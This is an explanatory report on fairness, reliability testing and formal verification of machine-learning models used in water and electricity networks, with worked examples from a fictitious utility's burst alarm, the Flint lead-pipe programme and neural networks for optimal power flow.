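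$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_k,\hat{Y})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s_k(t_i)-\bar{s}_k\bigr)\,\hat{y}(t_i)$$

where $s_k(t_i)$ is 1 if area *k* has a leak at time $t_i$, $\bar{s}_k$ is its average, and $\hat{y}(t_i)$ is 1 if the alarm is on. A leak in a well-served area sets off the alarm more often than leaks elsewhere, so its covariance is high. The covariance for every area has to stay between $-c$ and $c$, and a smaller *c* demands more fairness. The alarm is either on or off, which defeats search methods that rely on small improvements, so the researchers replaced the abrupt switch with a smooth curve during the search.

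The other approach reverses the priorities by maximising disparate impact directly, while letting accuracy fall by no more than a chosen percentage from its best achievable value. It uses a search method that doesn't need a smooth function, and it gave finer control over the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Reaching a disparate impact of about 0.8 lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Some improvement was possible with little or no such loss, as the most accurate of the fairer detectors roughly matched the ordinary ones and were at least as fair. Perfect equality reduced accuracy to 50%, the worst possible value, since a detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, treats every area alike.

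The 3 to 5 point loss of accuracy does not carry over to a working utility. A useless detector scores 50% on the test data, which suggests that leaks were present about half the time, whereas for the burst alarm a burst occurs on one zone-day in 500. When events are that rare, a small loss of accuracy can mean a very large number of false alarms. The test network was also tiny, and all the leaks were simulated.

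The journal article *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* (Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer, 2024) again defines protected groups for water systems and proposes generalised measures of group fairness. Tests on a real utility's records are hard to find, so a utility that wants to know how much performance it would lose by making a model fairer will have to calculate this from its own data.

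### The gap in the burst alarm

Of the fictitious utility's 100 zones, 60 have many meters and 40 have few. The burst alarm detects 90% of bursts overall, but its detection rate differs clearly between the two groups.

| | 60 well-metered zones | 40 sparsely metered zones |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 120 | 80 |
| Found | 114 | 66 |
| Missed | 6 | 14 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 82.5% |
| False alarms, at a rate of 1% | 599 | 399 |
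| Alarms of any kind per 1,000 zone-days | 11.9 | 11.6 |

How bad this looks depends on the measure:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of all alarms (ordinary disparate impact) | 11.6 ÷ 11.9 | 0.98 |
| Ratio of detection rates (Strotherm and Hammer's version) | 82.5% ÷ 95% | 0.87 |
| Difference in detection rates (equal opportunity) | 95% − 82.5% | 12.5 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 17.5% ÷ 5% | 3.5 |

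The ratio of all alarms is useless here because it is close to 1 only because most alarms are false and false alarms are equally common in both groups. The ratio of detection rates also passes the 0.8 test, yet a burst in a sparsely metered zone is three and a half times as likely to go unnoticed. Missed bursts harm residents, so the provider should report the miss rates and apply its limit on unequal performance to those rates.

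These figures rest on few events. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates runs from about 3 to 22 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Comparing single zones would be pointless because each has had only two bursts on average.

### Lower the threshold or add sensors?

If the utility lowers the alarm threshold in the 40 sparsely metered zones until the detection rate there reaches 95%, the model detects 76 of their 80 bursts, ten more than before. If the false-alarm rate in those zones rises from 1% to 3%, their 39,920 normal zone-days produce about 1,198 false alarms instead of 399. This adds about 80 false alarms for each additional burst detected.

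The change lowers overall accuracy only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.2%, but the control room would receive about two alarms a day instead of slightly more than one. In the sparsely metered zones, only 6% of alarms would be real bursts, down from 14%, so staff would be more tempted to dismiss alarms there.

The utility has other ways to close the gap:

| Option | Bursts found, out of 200 | False alarms | Gap in detection rates |
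|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 180 | 998 | 12.5 points |
| Lower the threshold in sparsely metered zones | 190 | About 1,800 | None |
| Raise the threshold in well-metered zones | 165 | Fewer than 998 | None |
| Add sensors until all zones perform alike | 190 | 998 | None |

Raising the threshold in the well-metered zones satisfies every fairness measure based on detection rates, but 15 more bursts go undetected and nobody gets better service. A fairness target should therefore come with a rule that no group's detection rate may fall.

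The utility can choose between a lower threshold and more sensors by comparing their costs. The 800 extra false alarms amount to 20 per sparsely metered zone every 1,000 days. If new sensors last 3,000 days, they are cheaper whenever equipping a zone costs less than checking 60 false alarms. Because installing a meter means digging a pit, sensors will rarely be cheaper if an engineer can check an alarm at a screen in ten minutes, but they might be if each check sends out a crew at night. The comparison leaves out other benefits of sensors, such as helping crews locate the burst.

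It also assumes that sensors alone explain the difference. If the 40 zones also have larger pipes, in which a small burst barely changes the flow, detection there may never reach 95% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even with more sensors. The utility could equip three or four zones first and measure the improvement in detection by opening hydrants there at agreed times, since waiting for real bursts would take years.

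Lowering the threshold takes an afternoon, while installing sensors takes months or years. A sensible plan may be to lower the threshold now, at least in zones where a missed burst would do the most harm, and raise it again as sensors are installed. Vaquet and colleagues want fairness considered from the start when placing sensors. They also recommend choosing locations that suit several tasks, because every installation requires construction work to reach the pipe.

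### Sharing out limited solar capacity

More sensors can improve detection in one district without worsening it in another. Electricity network operators, however, often have to divide limited capacity, so giving one customer more leaves less for others. When rooftop solar panels produce more power than the local grid can carry, the operator has to curtail some of them, limiting how much they feed in.

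According to *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025), customers close to a transformer can connect more solar capacity because their shorter cables have less impedance. An operator can make these capacities more equal, but the grid as a whole can then host less solar power. The paper proposes measuring this cost of fairness as the revenue lost from the solar power that the grid can no longer take.

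Fairness has several plausible meanings even without differences in location. Suppose two houses could feed 10 and 5 kilowatts into the grid, but it can take only 9.

| Rule | Larger system | Smaller system |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage of production | 6 kW | 3 kW |
| Same maximum feed-in | 4.5 kW | 4.5 kW |
| Same reduction in kilowatts | 7 kW | 2 kW |

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, show that existing curtailment schemes are versions of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory, which gives everyone the same fraction of a reference amount. Every house gets the same percentage if the reference is what each could produce, and the same maximum if the reference is an equal right to use the grid. Because the schemes differ in the reference they use, an operator that calls its scheme fair should state which one it chose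 and why.

Matt and colleagues also avoid assuming that a kilowatt-hour is worth the same to every household. Most fairness calculations assume this, although the operator cannot know people's private preferences. Water networks have the same problem. Even with equal detection rates, ten minutes without water pressure is a nuisance in most homes but an emergency for someone on home dialysis.

### Flint's lead pipes

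In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the service lines, which connect homes to the mains, and lead leached into the drinking water. The city then had to replace every service line containing lead or galvanised steel, but it did not know where those lines were, and digging crews were scarce.

Flint's pipe records consisted of hand-marked maps and more than 100,000 index cards. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared these records with pipes that crews or inspectors had checked. Of the 1,489 homes recorded as having copper pipes, about a quarter had lead or galvanised steel in at least one section.

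Abernethy and colleagues built a model that estimated each home's risk from property data, water tests and any usable old records. The model learned from each new excavation, but the early excavations were a poor sample because the city had chosen homes where it suspected lead or where vulnerable people lived. Crews found lead in 165 of the first 171 excavations of the main programme, and a model trained only on such homes would have predicted too much lead everywhere else. The researchers therefore asked for cheaper inspections across the whole city, using jets of water to expose a small section of pipe. A water utility whose records depend on complaints has a similar problem, and can reduce it by checking some places that nobody has complained about.

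In 2017, crews in Flint inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70%, according to *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019, republished from *The Atlantic*). Late in the year the rate exceeded 80%. The city then handed the programme to AECOM, an engineering firm, which set the model's predictions aside. By mid-December 2018, crews had inspected another 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15%.

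Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, give a formula for what this cost. Contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for an excavation that found nothing to replace. With a hit rate of *r*, the cost of replacing *N* lines is

$$C=5000N+3000N\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

Each replaced line costs $5,750 at a hit rate of 80% and $22,000 at 15%. At the lower rate, most of the money pays for digging up and reburying sound pipes.

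The city had reasons for the change. AECOM's project manager said that the administration did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had no work. Mayor Karen Weaver recalled residents asking why the crew had done a neighbour's house and not theirs, and decided that crews should dig at every house on selected blocks. The project manager also doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. There was also a technical concern, because some pipes that the water-jet inspections had identified as copper turned out to contain lead as well.

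The hit rate would have fallen somewhat anyway, because the 2017 crews had started in the areas with the most lead and the city had fewer lead pipes than early estimates suggested. But crews could still find lead easily in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead. Between January and August 2018, they made 163 excavations there and found lead at 156 of them (96%). In the Second Ward, they investigated 1,220 homes and found lead at 46 (4%). Water Online (2019) reported that an analysis submitted to the court found the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random.

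These figures show how two ideas of fairness can conflict. Digging at the same share of homes in every ward resembles the ordinary disparate impact standard, because it ignores whether a home has lead. Equal opportunity requires that a family with a lead pipe have the same chance of a prompt replacement in every ward. Residents can check only the first from the street, because they cannot see how many lead pipes remain in the ground. The 2018 programme met neither standard, since the Fifth Ward had the most lead and received the fewest excavations.

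In February 2019, after legal action by residents and campaign groups, the city agreed to return to the model. With limited exceptions, it had to dig first at a list of up to 5,200 addresses most likely to have hazardous pipes, according to the *Flint Safe Water Case Update* from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the plaintiffs. Webb and colleagues report that the hit rate then recovered almost to its earlier level. They built the model and so had an interest in the result, but the excavation records behind their 2018 analysis are public.

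City officials had hoped to finish the replacements by the end of 2019, but even with the model they missed repeated deadlines, and a federal court held the city in contempt in 2024. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* dates the completion of the required replacements to June 2025. By then the city had checked 28,000 pipes and replaced nearly 11,000. In 2016 the researchers had estimated that at least 20,600 would need replacing, so ranking homes well did not guarantee a good estimate of the total.

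Flint could check every home, as its mayor wanted, and still use the model. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, told Michigan Public that he supported checking every line and that the model could be used to decide which homes came first (*In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, 2019). A water utility can plan its sensors the same way by starting with the zones where the burst alarm misses the most bursts, publishing a date for every other zone, and testing a few low-priority zones early in case the ranking is wrong.

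## What testing can establish about a black-box model

The comparison between well-metered and sparsely metered zones assumed that the burst alarm's error rates were known, but a provider has to find them by testing. For a black-box model, this means feeding it readings and comparing its outputs with what happened in the network. Such testing can disprove the claim that the model never misses a burst by finding a single miss, but it cannot prove the claim, however many bursts the model detects, because the next readings may be unlike any in the test.

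Engineers can often use one test of physical equipment to predict the result of another. A pipe that holds at 10 bar will hold at 8. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is rarely possible with software. Its output can change abruptly, and its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than too much of one identifiable stress. A neural network that detects a small pipe burst and a large one may still miss one in between.

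### Three claims to keep apart

A provider that calls its model "validated" may be making any of these claims:

- **The model meets its specification.** For example, it detects at least 90% of bursts and raises false alarms on at most 1% of normal zone-days.
- **The specification is right.** A model that meets it really does protect people and property well enough.
- **The model will keep performing.** Its error rates next year will be close to those in the test.

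Tests give direct evidence only that the model meets its specification. If the specification counts a pipe burst as detected whenever the alarm sounds on the same day, a model can pass even if its alarm sounds ten hours after the street has flooded. Finding such a mistake in the specification requires a risk analysis and people who know the network. Any claim about how the model will perform next year is a forecast, so monitoring has to continue after release.

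### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a model misses each burst with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it detects *n* bursts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the provider needs a run so long that a model with a miss rate of *p* would complete it at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

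Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes **299 bursts without a miss**, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes **2,995**. If the model misses one burst, the 1% claim needs 473 bursts instead of 299. For 99% confidence, the number of bursts needed without a miss rises to about 4.6/*p*, where *p* is the claimed upper limit on the miss rate (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

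The burst alarm detected 180 of 200 bursts, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 85% to 93%. The true rate could be 90% or higher, but this test does not establish that. To establish a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the test would have needed to record at most 12 misses in the 200 bursts.

### The reliability levels of IEC 61508

Safety engineers already rate such figures on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs), defined in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the failure rates permitted at each level for functions needed less than once a year. The last two columns of the table show how many bursts a model would have to detect without a miss to prove that its failure rate is below each level's upper limit, and how long the fictitious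 utility would wait for that many bursts.

| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Bursts without a miss, at 95% confidence | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 4 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 41 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 410 years |

A single zone has two bursts in 1,000 days on average, so its alarm is needed less than once a year and the table applies. The alarm's 10% miss rate is at the outer edge of SIL 1, and testing has not established that the alarm meets that level. If the utility treats the alarm for the whole network as one function, it is needed about 73 times a year, and the standard's limits are in dangerous failures per hour instead. Twenty misses in 24,000 hours is about 80 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

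These figures are useful for comparison, but meeting them does not certify a model. Ladkin notes that the standard sets figures for complete safety functions and none for software alone, because it treats software faults as systematic rather than random. Each level also has design and documentation requirements, which are hard to apply to trained models. Lundteigen explains that engineers cannot fully specify what such a model does or review its code as they would a conventional program's. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes ways to use AI in safety functions, and work on a formal standard is under way.

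The burst alarm is also only part of a safety function, since an operator has to respond to it. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred with exceptional care in training and alarm design. If the one-in-ten figure held at the fictitious utility, staff would mishandle the alarms for 9% of bursts, in addition to the 10% that would raise no alarm, so almost one burst in five would get no proper response.

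Under HSE's guidance, an alarm and its operator need a SIL 1 or SIL 2 rating only if the site claims that they fail less than one time in ten. The utility cannot make that claim, so it should plan its other protection accordingly. The burst alarm is still a safety component under the AI Act, because the Act's definition has no reliability threshold.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

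A miss rate of 10% is modest enough to test. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with far stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft systems. They calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge of a system should believe after it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

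Setting *t* equal to $t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In their example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must essentially believe, before testing, that the system will run that long.

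A supplier's good record elsewhere is only limited evidence that its model will work for a new buyer. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a supplier's detector has worked at all ten utilities that have used it, the expected chance that it will work at an eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate assumes that the eleventh network resembles the other ten.

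Others have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They add that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that these tests raise doubts about the simulator and the program that judges whether each output was correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

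An operator can therefore use a few years of records to test a model that advises an engineer at the burst alarm's level of performance. A model that closed valves by itself might need a failure rate a thousand times lower, so its provider would need evidence other than test results, such as a mathematical proof about the model or an independent safeguard around it.

### Trials that are not independent

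The 3/*p* rule holds only under the strict conditions Ladkin lists: test inputs must have the same distribution as future inputs, someone must observe every failure, and the outcome of one trial must not depend on earlier ones. In one of Ladkin's examples, a new user's inputs match the old operating records except for one combination that occasionally switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which its safety function fails.

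Water networks seldom meet these conditions. Some bursts go undiscovered, so nobody counts them as misses. Others come in clusters, as when a hard frost breaks ten old pipes of the same type in a week, and a model that detects one of them will probably detect them all. If 299 detected bursts came in groups of about ten that behaved alike, they would count as only about 30 independent trials and would show a miss rate below 10%, not below 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a Bayesian method for assessors who doubt that their trials are independent.

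Test data can also be too similar to the training data. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a leak detector from their own research programme with a reported accuracy of 100%. The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water at 15 combinations of flow speeds. For each combination there was one 30-second recording without a leak, one with a single leak and one with two. The original researchers had cut the recordings into short overlapping windows, trained the model on the earlier part of each recording and tested it on the later part. The training data therefore included every flow condition in the test.

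Suleiman and colleagues instead withheld one flow condition at a time from training and tested the model on that.

| | Conditions seen in training | Conditions not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in their own runs | 93.3% | 59.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% in the original study | 34.1% |
| Leaks missed | – | 10.2% |

Accuracy here includes telling one leak from two, which is harder than detecting a leak. The false-alarm rate is more worrying for a control room. At 34%, the burst alarm would raise about 34 false alarms a day instead of one. None of the nine types of model in the study exceeded 62% accuracy on unseen conditions, so a better algorithm would not have solved the problem. The rig is small, and the researchers had to infer the flow conditions for six of the 15 combinations, but accuracy was even lower, at 50.9%, on the nine with reliable labels.

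### When the network changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in operation. New plastic pipes change how pressure waves travel, a hot summer changes demand, and rooftop solar panels can reverse the flow of power in a street. How much accuracy a model loses depends partly on its inputs. In *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026), a model that classifies grid faults was trained on data without local generators and then tested on a grid that had them. With one set of input features, its accuracy was 89% to 90%, compared with 91.3% for a model trained on all the scenarios. With another set, it was 81% to 84%, compared with 87.3%.

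A model can raise many more false alarms at a new location without a drop in its summary score. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained fault detectors on simulated measurements from eight protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines. They tested each detector at its own relay and at the other seven. The average F1 score was 0.730 at the detectors' own relays and 0.734 at the others. But the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, while the share of missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8%, and these changes offset each other in the score. For the worst pair of relays, the false-alarm rate was about 91%.

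Adding sensors can also worsen a model's performance, even though they provide more information. *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection* (2025) added measurement points to a test grid after training. Two types of graph neural network lost about 25% of their F1 score, and simpler recurrent networks fell below 50%. A utility that adds meters to its sparsely metered zones should therefore retest the burst alarm before assuming that the new meters improve it.

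### From simulated leaks to real repair records

Most published results for water networks come from simulations. Vaquet and colleagues add that researchers often use very small networks and artificial demand, such as a simple sine curve. The relay data above came from *EvEMTBench* (2026), whose developers state that it does not establish performance on field measurements or readiness for deployment. Outside infrastructure, *RealPDEBench* (2026) tested models on real measurements of physical systems and found that training on real instead of simulated data improved results by 9% to 79%.

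Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, compared the usual kind of simulated test with a utility's repair records. Their system locates leaks from pressure readings and recommends digging only when the evidence is strong enough. They tried it on a Chinese city's water network, which has 541 junctions and 23 pressure sensors.

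| | Usual simulated test | 194 repairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events on which the system recommended action | 20.0% | 2.6% (5 repairs) |
| Share of those recommendations that were correct | 81.8% | 60% (3 of 5) |

The 60% is based on only five recommendations, so it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 15% to 95%. The fall in the number of recommendations is much clearer. The median leak in the repair records lost about 0.1 litres per second and changed the pressure by 2 millimetres of water, while the assumed measurement noise was 150 millimetres. In simulation, leaks could be distinguished from the noise only at around 10 to 20 litres per second, and every leak in the records was below 4 litres per second.

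Even with a sensor at every junction and readings averaged over five nights, only 17 of the 194 leaks would have stood out clearly, so a better algorithm could not have closed this gap. The fault was in the specification, because the usual test had assumed the wrong leaks. Measuring the flow into each district worked better and identified the right district for 85 of the repairs.

Mu and colleagues used the locations and sizes of real leaks but simulated the pressure readings that the leaks would have caused, so the study is not a full field trial. The results might have been worse with live sensors.

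### State the operating range and set the limits

A utility can avoid many of these mistakes by testing in a fixed order, starting with a written operating range. For the burst alarm, the range would specify the smallest burst, in litres per second, that the model should find, the pressures and seasons covered, the number of working sensors a zone needs, and the longest acceptable delay. Comparing the range with repair records shows whether it covers past events, but not whether it will cover next year's.

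The provider must then set acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. Misses, false alarms and delay each need their own limit, because a combined score can hide a change like the one at the relays. Each group of zones also needs its own limit. The limits should allow for chance. For example, a provider that wants to show a detection rate of at least 90% might permit at most 12 misses in 200 bursts. A model with a true detection rate of 95% would then pass about 80% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 3% of the time.

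The burst alarm had 20 misses, so it would fail. The same result supports a claim of at least 85%, but the provider cannot switch to that claim after the test. The risk analysis must determine whether 85% would be safe enough.

### Hold out later periods and whole zones

The provider then trains the model on one part of the records and tests it on another. The provider should split the records by date and by zone before calculating any averages or cutting the readings into windows. Splitting individual readings at random would repeat the mistake in the pipeline study.

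A method can perform differently in later periods. On a simulated two-year benchmark, the method in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) detected 11 of 12 leaks in the first year and 11 of 16 in the second. In the second year, it found all seven sudden leaks but only four of the nine that grew slowly. There are too few leaks to prove a decline, but a test should report sudden and slow leaks separately because a combined rate would hide this difference.

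The fictitious utility also has few bursts to test on. If it held out 20 zones for the last 300 days, it could expect only 12 bursts in the test. It can instead withhold each group of zones in turn, so that every burst is used once to test a model that has not seen that zone. This measures how well the training method works in new zones. It does not test the final model directly, because each round trains a slightly different one, and it cannot show what happens in conditions missing from the records, such as a severe drought.

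### Replay incidents and inject faults

In a replay, engineers feed the model the stored readings from a past incident and note whether and when it raises an alarm. They should use only incidents outside the training data. If the model compares new readings with earlier ones, the replay should begin well before the incident so that the model has those earlier readings. A replay can show that the model would have caught last winter's worst pipe burst two hours before the first phone call reporting it, but engineers cannot use replays to test the model on bursts that nobody found.

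Engineers can fill some of the gaps by injecting faults. They can simulate leaks, freeze a meter's reading, delay the data or disconnect a sensor, and they can open hydrants in the real network. The simulation used for testing should differ from the one used for training, as in the L-Town tests by Artelt and colleagues.

Faults that should have no effect are worth injecting. Ladkin describes software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Fault injection shows how a model responds to the faults that engineers thought of, but not how often those faults occur. A detection rate from injected faults is therefore not an estimate of the detection rate in operation.

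### Run the model in shadow

In shadow operation, the model receives live data and the utility records its alarms, but the control room works as before. At the fictitious utility, the control room would still rely on residents' reports. Shadow operation is the first test of the complete data connection, with real delays, broken meters and current demand.

Ninety days of shadow operation would produce about 90 false alarms if the rate is still 1%, enough for a utility to notice if the rate has doubled. Only about 18 bursts would occur in that time, so even if the model found them all, the utility could conclude only that its miss rate is below about 15%. Shadow operation is therefore a much better test of false alarms than of misses, and it does not test how staff will react once they rely on the model.

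The utility also has to find out whether a burst really occurred. It should record the time of each shadow alarm and then send someone to check it, both to tell false alarms from undiscovered bursts and because it cannot responsibly ignore a likely burst for the sake of a test. Misses are harder to find. The burst alarm misses 20 bursts in 98,822 zone-days without an alarm, so inspecting such days at random would find about one miss in every 4,900 checks. Listening surveys in zones where the night flow has gradually risen are more efficient.

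A retrained model needs testing again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault in a program can introduce another, with no limit on the harm the new fault does, and retraining changes far more of a model than a typical repair changes of a program. The utility can run the new version in shadow beside the old one and compare them fairly, because both receive the same readings. To learn which version is better, engineers then need to investigate only the days on which the two disagree, although this won't reveal bursts that both versions miss.

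## Proving limits on a model's behaviour and building safeguards around it

A test covers only the inputs that engineers tried. For some neural networks, engineers can also use formal verification, in which a computer proves a statement about the model's behaviour for every input in a given range. A provider that cannot obtain such a proof can instead put equipment around the model to limit the damage from a wrong output.

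### What a proof consists of

A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a property that the output must have. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes it in one line, where $\Phi$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ the region and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of unsafe outputs:

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{X}:\ \Phi(x)\notin\mathcal{S}$$

For the burst alarm, the region could be all readings in which two neighbouring pressures are at least half a bar below normal and the zone's inflow is at least 10 litres per second above normal. The unsafe output would be "no alarm". A verifier then proves that the model raises the alarm for every reading in the region, finds a counterexample for which it doesn't, or runs out of time. Developers can add a counterexample to the training data.

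### A case small enough to do by hand

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Take a network with two of them,

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x),\qquad 0.4\le x\le 0.6,$$

and suppose that *y* must never exceed 0.3.

**Interval bounds** need the least computation of any method. They carry a range of values through the network step by step. Here 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2, as does the other unit's. Adding the two upper bounds gives *y* ≤ 0.4, which does not prove the limit of 0.3.

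The limit holds. The first unit is positive only when *x* is above 0.5 and the other only when *x* is below 0.5, so they never contribute at the same time, and the true maximum is 0.2. Interval bounds don't capture this because they are computed as if each unit had its own *x*. The interval-bound result is therefore inconclusive and is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

**Branch and bound** splits the region and repeats the quick calculation on each piece. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.5, the first unit's output is 0 and the second's is at most 0.2. For *x* between 0.5 and 0.6, the first unit's output is at most 0.2 and the second's is 0. So *y* ≤ 0.2 on both pieces, which proves the limit.

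**Linear bounds** replace the fixed upper limit on each unit with a straight line. For any *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) ≤ 0.5*z* + 0.1. Adding the lines for both units gives

$$y\le 0.5(2x-1)+0.1+0.5(1-2x)+0.1=0.2$$

The *x* cancels, so this method proves the limit without splitting. In a deep network the lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so linear bounds can be inconclusive too.

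**Mixed-integer programming** describes the network exactly. It gives each unit a switch *r* that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input *z* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output *a* must satisfy

$$a\ge 0,\quad a\ge z,\quad a\le 0.2\,r,\quad a\le z+0.2(1-r)$$

Setting *r* = 0 forces *a* to be 0, and *r* = 1 forces *a* to equal *z*. A solver then finds the largest *y* these conditions allow, which is 0.2, and an *x* that produces it.

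Each added switch doubles the number of combinations, so 150 switches have about 10⁴⁵. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them. Branch and bound works in much the same way, and also gives an exact answer if it runs long enough. But the problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. Verifiers therefore usually rely on bounds for large networks. A verifier that uses bounds never approves an unsafe network if the software is correct, but it may fail to approve a safe one.

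### Early proofs for electricity grids

Power engineers took up these methods early. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, checked networks that classify a grid's operating state as safe or unsafe. The safety criteria included N-1 security, meaning that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, and stability after small disturbances. The test grids had 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect.

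Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis took a state that the network classified as safe and used a mixed-integer program to find the smallest lead of the "safe" score over the "unsafe" score among all states within a set distance. If that lead was positive, the network classified every state within that distance as safe. When the search found a state classified as unsafe, they calculated whether it really was unsafe, because a classifier should change its answer at the true boundary. They retrained the network for the 9-bus grid on states it had misclassified, which made it more accurate and more robust.

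Optimal power flow is the search for the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment. Neural networks can imitate this calculation much faster than a conventional solver, but their settings may break the grid's limits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) studied networks with three hidden layers of 50 units each. They imitated the simplified "DC" version of the problem, which uses linear equations.

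The researchers generated 100,000 examples in which each load varied between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They compared the worst violation of generator limits in these examples with the worst that a mixed-integer program could find anywhere in that range. The table shows four of their seven grids, with averages over five networks for each.

| Grid | Worst among the examples | Worst in the whole range | Ratio |
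|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.1 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 5.2 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 7.7 |

The 998 MW in the 118-bus grid is almost a quarter of that grid's maximum load. For line limits in the same grid, the ratio was 32.7. Yet the networks' average error in predicted generation was below 1% on every grid, so an ordinary test report would have looked excellent. The program also found that no demand in the range could overload a line in the 57-bus grid.

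The true worst cases may be even higher. To simplify the calculation, the researchers fixed more than half of the units as permanently on or off because those units never switched in the 100,000 examples. Any of these units could still switch at some other demand, and the calculation would not cover that demand correctly.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the operating range, so Venzke and colleagues recommend training a network on a wider range than it will operate in. In three grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the operating range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

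Finding the worst violations took about five minutes on a laptop. Calculating how far the settings could be from the optimum was harder. It took 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid, and the solver had not finished after three hours for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) later adapted grid problems to faster verifiers that run on graphics processors. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) reduced the violations by including the grid's equations in training.

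### What verifiers can handle now

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved on to the full AC problem, which has nonlinear equations, for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They calculated linear bounds during training so that training reduced the worst case directly, then verified the finished neural networks against every operational limit. Verification here means calculating a guaranteed ceiling on each violation, and the ceiling can be above zero.

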